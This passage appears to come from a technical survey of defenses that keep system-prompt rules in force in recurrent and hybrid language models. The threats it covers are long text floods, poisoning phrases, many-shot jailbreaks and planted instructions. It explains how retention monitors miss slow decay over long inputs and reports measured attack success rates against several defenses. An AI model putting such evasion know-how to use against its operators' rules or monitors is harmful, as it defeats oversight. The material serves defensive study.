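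Thapliyal varied prompt length only from 5 to 120 tokens. The detector averages its layers' outputs over all tokens, so it could miss harmful text in longer inputs. Direct attacks scored about 3.7 on average and harmless prompts about −1.5, with the threshold at 0. If every token contributed equally, harmful text would have to make up roughly 29% of an input to reach the threshold. A many-shot jailbreak might well exceed that share, since most of it consists of harmful dialogues, but a single harmful request after 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would not.

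### Floods in which no token looks unusual

None of these detectors seems likely to catch a long flood of ordinary text. CLASP evaluates one token at a time, and a flood of encyclopedia articles contains no text about forgetting. A norm monitor flags spikes, and Thapliyal's detector flags harmful content. SpectralGuard comes closest because it measures retention, but its alarm depends on the lowest value of ρ in the last ten tokens. A channel that keeps 99.9% of its content at each token keeps 99% over ten tokens but only 0.005% over 10,000.

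Bonetto acknowledges that an attacker could spread the decay over hundreds of tokens and suggests a longer window. A longer window wouldn't help as long as the alarm uses the minimum, because the lowest of 10,000 values of 0.999 is still 0.999. The monitor has to multiply the factors together. For each channel, it could start a running total at the end of the system prompt and add −log a at every token, where a is the retention factor at that token. When the total reaches 4.6, the channel holds 1% of what it held at the start. Six strongly erasing tokens and 46,000 tokens with a factor of 0.9999 would both trigger an alarm set at that total. This takes one addition per token for each channel, or for each head in Mamba-2.

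This total measures fading but not crowding, so it doesn't measure the system prompt's share of the state. To capture both, the operator could run a second copy of the recurrence that starts from the state at the end of the system prompt and applies the same erasing steps as the original but none of the new writes. Because the update is linear, the copy would contain exactly the part of the current state that comes directly from the old one, and comparing its size with that of the current state would give its share. The same method works for delta-rule memories such as those in Kimi K3, where a single retention factor can't describe what a token erases. It would roughly double the memory needed for the state and add another update per token.

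Even an exact share can mislead, because later layers may still read a faint instruction and a hybrid model may recover it from its attention cache. Many channels also forget quickly whatever the text, so an average over channels would look alarming after a few sentences of even harmless text. The monitor would have to focus on the channels that carry the instruction, and finding them takes experiments on each model.

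A rough counterpart for attention models is the average attention from the last token of a prompt to the instructions, which can include the system prompt. *LEMON* (2026) uses this measure as one of its baselines. A low value is supposed to predict that a jailbreak will succeed. Long harmless inputs would also lower the value by spreading attention over more tokens, so a fixed threshold would flag long documents as well as attacks.

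Trends might be more informative than any single value. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) argues that a jailbreak detector for Transformers should track how uncertainty in the intermediate layers changes from token to token, as well as summarizing it once per prompt. A detector for recurrent models could track retention in the same way. A sudden drop would suggest a poisoning phrase, and a slow, steady decline would suggest a flood.

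But an honest user who pastes in a very long contract would cause the same slow decline as an attacker. A cumulative measure can't distinguish the two, so it would be better for estimating how much the model may have forgotten than for deciding whether to reject the input. To be worth using, it should also predict forgetting better than a simple token count. If the retention factors hardly vary in ordinary text, the running total is roughly proportional to the text's length, and the operator could set an alarm at 50,000 tokens without looking inside the model. Researchers could test this by giving a model a rule, adding ordinary texts of different kinds but equal length, and checking whether the running total predicts which ones make it break the rule.

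## Keeping instructions in force during long inputs

An operator who expects a long input to weaken the system prompt's instructions can repeat them after the input. In a recurrent layer, the repeated instructions enter the state at full strength, however little remains of the first copy.

Le Mercier and colleagues tested two weaker versions of this on Mamba. One put the reminder just before the questions, and the other began with a warning to ignore any later instruction to forget. The averages below cover the first six attacking phrases. The published table lists a score of 0 for the seventh in all four settings, so including it would lower every average by a seventh without changing their order.

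| Added instruction | Clean score | Average score, six phrases | Correct out of 240, clean | Correct out of 240, with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.075 | 149 | 129 |
| Reminder after the text | 0.275 | 0.147 | 153 | 138 |
| Warning before the text | 0.192 | 0.118 | 143 | 134 |
| Both | 0.208 | 0.108 | 145 | 133 |

On clean prompts, the score rose by four correct answers with the reminder and fell by six with the warning, and either change could be due to chance. Under attack, the reminder raised the score for all six phrases. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the warning makes Mamba worse, perhaps by adding noise. But under attack without the reminder, Mamba scored higher with the warning for five of the six phrases. The warning adds only a few dozen tokens to a prompt of nearly 2,000, so its length can't explain much.

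The reminder named the abstract without repeating its contents, so it could only help the model use information still in its state. A system prompt is usually short enough to repeat in full, which should work better.

Tests on Transformers also support putting the instruction last. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) planted instructions in texts that a model had to answer questions about. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B carried out the planted instruction, averaged over five kinds of attack.

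| Defense | Short texts | Texts of about 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Warning before the text | 43% | 81% |
| User's instruction repeated after the text | 29% | 25% |

The warning stopped working as the text grew, but the repeated instruction kept working. Repetition was still far from a complete defense, and attacks on long texts succeeded 52% of the time against a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

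The retention factor of a recurrent model determines how often a rule needs repeating. Suppose the software repeats a 200-token system prompt after every 5,000 tokens, which adds 4% to the input, and all writes start out equally large. With a factor of 0.9999, the prompt's share of the state stays between about 3% and 5% at any length, while the share of a single copy would fall to 0.00009% after 100,000 tokens. With a factor of 0.999, the share would drop to about 0.1% before each repeat, even with the same schedule. Delta-rule models should tolerate repetition especially well, because they write only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns.

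### Saving the state and putting it back

Instead of repeating the text of the system prompt, the software could save the recurrent state h_s that the prompt produced. After n more tokens, a layer's state is

h = P h_s + W

where P is the product of the n transition matrices and W is what the later tokens wrote. Replacing h with h_s would bring back the whole prompt but discard everything the layer had kept from the text. The software could instead add back only the missing part:

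h + (I − P) h_s = h_s + W

The result is the state the layer would have if the later tokens had written the same things but erased none of the prompt. With a retention factor of 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, P is 0.37, so the software would add 63% of the saved state. In a delta-rule layer, P isn't a single number, but the second copy of the recurrence proposed earlier for monitoring contains what P leaves of h_s, so subtracting that copy from h_s gives the missing part.

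In this example, the prompt's share of the state would rise from 1.1% to 3.0%. With a factor of 0.999, it would rise from 0.0008% to 15%, because such a channel has also lost most of the flood. But a channel that decays this fast rarely holds old text during training, so later layers might process that text incorrectly.

*Priming* (2026) uses similar algebra to combine the states of separately processed pieces of text. In a single layer the combination can be exact, and if nothing decays, it is the sum of the states.

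The algebra does not hold between layers, where the model applies nonlinear functions. Suppose such a function squares its input, and the prompt alone would supply 2 and the text alone 3. Processing them together passes (2 + 3)² = 25 to the next layer, but adding the separate results gives 4 + 9 = 13. The difference of 12 comes from the interaction between the prompt and the text.

In a real model, that interaction includes the rule's effect on how the model processes later text. If the rule is to treat instructions in web pages as data, the deeper layers may have stored a page's instruction as a command while the rule was too weak in memory to affect processing. Adding the rule back doesn't correct what they stored. Adding it back should work better for a rule about the answer itself, such as which language to use.

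Re-adding a system prompt's state is only a proposed defense, as a limited search found no experiment that tests it. In the closest experiment, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one context with the state from another, and the state determined the language of the answer. A defender could try combining the cache of the whole conversation with the state saved after the system prompt.

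However, a state saved that early contains nothing from the conversation, and the hybrid that Lee and colleagues tested performed worse without the state it had built from the document. Adding the prompt back therefore seems safer than replacing the state. Either method would also have to work better than repeating the rule, which needs no access to the model's internals.

A saved state takes little storage. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin et al., 2026) reports that one saved state of Qwen3.5-4B takes up about 49 MiB, as much as the key-value cache for roughly 1,600 tokens. Every conversation with the same system prompt could share one copy.

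Serving software already saves such states to avoid processing the same text twice, and *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) mentions long shared system prompts as one use. The software has to save the state at the right moment, because it cannot cut a later state back to an earlier position (*HiState*, 2026) and a pass through the model reveals the recurrent state only where the pass ends (*FrontierReplay*, 2026). Saving the state does not protect the rule by itself, since the text that follows still weakens the prompt.

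Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026) designed *ReplaySSM* for speed. It keeps a saved state and a buffer of recent inputs, so going back a few tokens takes little computation. A monitor that detected a sudden drop in retention could also use it to return to the state before a suspicious phrase and skip the phrase. In a hybrid model, the software would also have to delete the phrase from the attention cache.

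### When clearing old text removes the rule

Some remedies for an overloaded memory make the system prompt less secure. The sliding-window method that stabilized Mamba-2 on long inputs, for example, subtracts everything older than the window, including the system prompt.

A speed optimization can have the same effect. To avoid storing many recurrent states, Liu and colleagues rebuild them from recent text when a new request branches off from an earlier one. They keep the recurrent layers' inputs for 4 tokens in every block of 64 and replay the most recent ones, up to 5% of the tokens in the text the two requests share. The replayed tokens therefore come from at most the last 80% of that text, which usually excludes a system prompt at the start, even in a short conversation.

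This hardly affected their test scores. With the full attention cache still available, three hybrids kept 91–100% of their average performance on long-document and retrieval tests. But those tests mostly reward finding and using facts, which hybrids can get from the cache. They don't measure whether the models still followed their system prompts, and the results of Afendulev and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. The danger may be smaller than it looks, because the model computed the saved inputs while the system prompt was present, so they may carry traces of it. Anyone who deploys this method should test whether the model obeys its rules as well as recalls facts.

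A window could also exempt the rule. If w is the window's length and P_w is the product of the transition matrices inside it, the software could use

h_t − P_w h_(t−w) + h_s

This removes everything from before the window and puts the system prompt back. In a layer without decay, a 200-token prompt would keep a 2% share with a 10,000-token window, however long the input. Without the window, its share would fall to 0.2% after 100,000 tokens. This proposal is also exact only within one layer.

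Designers could build such protection into the model by reserving some channels for the system prompt. In Mamba, a gate of zero keeps everything in a channel and writes nothing new. If the software held the reserved channels' gates at zero after the system prompt ended, neither a flood nor a poisoning phrase could change what they stored. A full-retention channel still collects everything the attacker writes. The model would need training with reserved channels to learn to use them, and they would leave less of the state for everything else. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* reports that recall grows roughly in proportion to the size of the state, so reserving a sixteenth of it might reduce recall by about a sixteenth. This proposal is also untested.

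### A permanent cache for the system prompt

Hybrids already store the system prompt in their attention caches, but some software compresses or discards old entries. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested system prompts that combined ordinary instructions with an instruction not to reveal the prompt. As compression increased, the models kept following the ordinary instructions fairly well but soon began to reveal the prompt. At extreme compression, they revealed less of it, presumably because they had lost the text. An operator who checks only whether a model follows ordinary instructions could therefore miss that it has stopped following a security rule.

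The obvious remedy is to exempt the system prompt from compression and eviction. In Qwen3.5-4B, the cache takes about 32 KiB per token, so a 200-token prompt needs only about 6 MiB. Hybrids whose attention reads a selection of the text could always include the prompt, which in Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about a tenth of the 2,048 selected positions. Models with sliding-window attention could always attend to the prompt as well as the window. These changes are simple enough to be plausible, but as defenses for hybrids they too are still proposals.

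Adding full attention layers takes much more memory. Each of the eight in Qwen3.5-4B uses about 4 KiB per token, or 4 GB for a million tokens. An added layer that attended only to a 200-token system prompt would need less than 1 MiB. Placement also matters, since Kale and colleagues found that hybrids do most of their lookups in about two late attention layers.

A permanent cache would probably be most useful for details, such as a list of permitted tools. It may not help much with rules about how to respond. Afendulev and colleagues' models, for example, could recite the language rule from the cache but rarely followed it.

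Software could also increase the model's attention to the cached prompt, as Xiang did with Transformers. This made text prediction slightly worse, and in multi-turn conversations there was only a trend toward better adherence. In a hybrid, the added attention might mainly help the model recite a rule that its recurrent layers no longer apply.

### Training models to keep early instructions

The extra training that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used to keep Mamba-2 stable also made the early part of the input matter less, so training on longer inputs may not by itself protect a system prompt.

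Training has to reward remembering. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* shows that ordinary training leaves some of the memory's capacity unused. Changing the last 20% of training improved recall without a larger state or more training text. Also, a linear-attention model that couldn't reliably copy text from its input learned to reproduce long passages accurately after fine-tuning on copying.

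For system prompts, another proposal is to train the model on examples that begin with a rule, continue with a long text that is either irrelevant or written to override the rule, and end with a question whose correct answer depends on the rule. Apart from the expense of training on long examples, the main risk is that the model learns to give too much weight to whatever came first and fails to follow a legitimate correction by the operator. The examples would therefore have to include such corrections.

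### Fine-tuning and late examples against many-shot jailbreaks

Many-shot jailbreaks can succeed even when the model remembers its instructions, so they call for different training. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations as well as attacks that ended with the assistant responding properly. They also tested removing the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, which forces attackers to invent their own. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses after the longest attacks, averaged over two AI judges. These attacks had 28 examples on the third set and 48 on the others.

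| Test set | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 55 | 99 | 98 | 97.5 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 78.5 | 100 | 96 | 99.5 |
| Insulting the user | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Removing the markers was enough for harmful requests but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect removing them worked partly because this small model couldn't make sense of the invented markers, so a stronger model might benefit less.

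Anil and colleagues found that such measures increased the number of examples an attack needed but didn't change how quickly further examples helped it. Ackerman and Panickssery later found that fine-tuning largely removed the benefit of further examples. They attribute this to training on attacks that used invented markers, without which the model didn't generalize.

Longer attacks might still work. Extrapolating from one test set, they estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 models with up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length seems possible.

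The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But its style in long ordinary conversations got worse. In direct comparisons, the judges preferred the original model's responses in 52–59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18–23%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose SafeEnd, a defense that needs no training. It adds one fixed example of a refused harmful request after the user's request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the many-shot jailbreak attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense, 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds per request and hardly increased refusals of harmless requests.

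The results need checking. The paper reports the same undefended rate, 63.5%, for 32 harmful examples in the main comparison and for 64 elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main comparison gives 39.5%, but the text on longer attacks gives 22.0% as the starting rate and 39.5% as the highest. The paper's explanation is also partly wrong. It claims that the added example changes the model's internal representation of the request, but in these models later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the example can only influence what comes after it, including the answer.

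Neither paper tested a recurrent model. Fine-tuning should partly carry over, because a flood of text can't erase what training stored in the weights. But to recognize invented dialogues as fake, a model has to keep track of the fact that they are inside a user's message. A Transformer can look back at the marker that opened the message, while a recurrent model has to keep that fact in its state for tens of thousands of tokens. SafeEnd avoids this problem by placing its example at the end of the input, so the state doesn't have to retain it for long. Both methods mainly protect trained refusals, so an operator's rules would need separate training or a separate example at the end.

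### Shorter inputs and separate passes

An operator can also limit how much text comes between the rule and the answer. The limit has to apply to the whole conversation, or an attacker could spread the flood over many messages. It also removes much of the reason for using a recurrent model, which is that it can process long inputs with little compute. And it doesn't stop short poisoning phrases.

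Phan and colleagues propose a filter that can shorten a text more selectively. It splits the text into short passages and keeps only those that fit both the question and one another. For long texts, it kept 40 passages. On Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 76% to 0.4% and raised accuracy from 30% to 89%. When the attacker knew how the filter worked and wrote passages on the same topic as the text, 23% of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to 65%.

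Such a filter should remove most of a flood of irrelevant articles before the model reads it, although Phan and colleagues did not test floods or recurrent models. The filter limits the number of passages but not their length. Because it splits text at the ends of sentences, a flood without full stops might count as one passage, so the operator would also need to set a maximum length. Filtering works better for questions with a short answer somewhere in the text than for tasks that depend on all of it, such as reviewing a contract.

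For those tasks, the software could divide the text and process each piece in a separate pass. It could split 100,000 tokens into 34 pieces of about 3,000, start each pass from the saved state of the system prompt, and have the model write a short note on each piece. A final pass would answer from the notes. With a retention factor of 0.9999, 74% of the prompt's contribution would remain at the end of each pass, compared with 0.005% after reading all 100,000 tokens in one pass. A poisoning phrase could damage only one pass, and the division would break a many-shot jailbreak with 256 examples of 270 tokens each into groups of about 11.

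The proposal to protect system prompts by reading a long input in pieces, then working from notes on each piece, might not reduce accuracy much, earlier results suggest. Falcon-Mamba answered questions better from one random piece of a long document than from the whole document. Recurrent layers also need about the same computation for many short passes as for one long pass. However, the model could miss connections between pieces, and an instruction planted in one piece could reach the final pass through a note. The software should therefore repeat the system prompt's rule after the notes and treat the notes as untrusted.

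### Checks outside the model

Phan and colleagues also compared their filter with MELON, a defense that runs the model a second time without the user's task. If the model still takes the same action, the action probably came from the text it was reading. For agents based on Llama-3.1-70B, MELON reduced the success rate of planted tool calls from 96.5% to 8.5%. It worked badly for questions about long texts, where accuracy fell from 30% to 23%. A separate detector trained to find and remove planted instructions stopped every attack on those texts, but when the attacker led up to the instruction with natural conversation, the model answered only 20% of the questions correctly.

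A checker that reads the same long text can be flooded too, especially if it is a recurrent model. The operator can instead give the checker only the rule and the proposed answer or action. If the checker's verdict is unreadable, the operator can treat it as a refusal.

Ordinary software is enough to enforce some rules. If an agent may not send payments without approval, the payment system can reject any payment that lacks it. This check runs outside the model, so long inputs don't affect it, and it works the same way for recurrent models and Transformers. Ordinary software can't enforce rules that require judgment, such as discussing only the bank's own products. Those rules still depend on whether the model retains the instruction and follows it.
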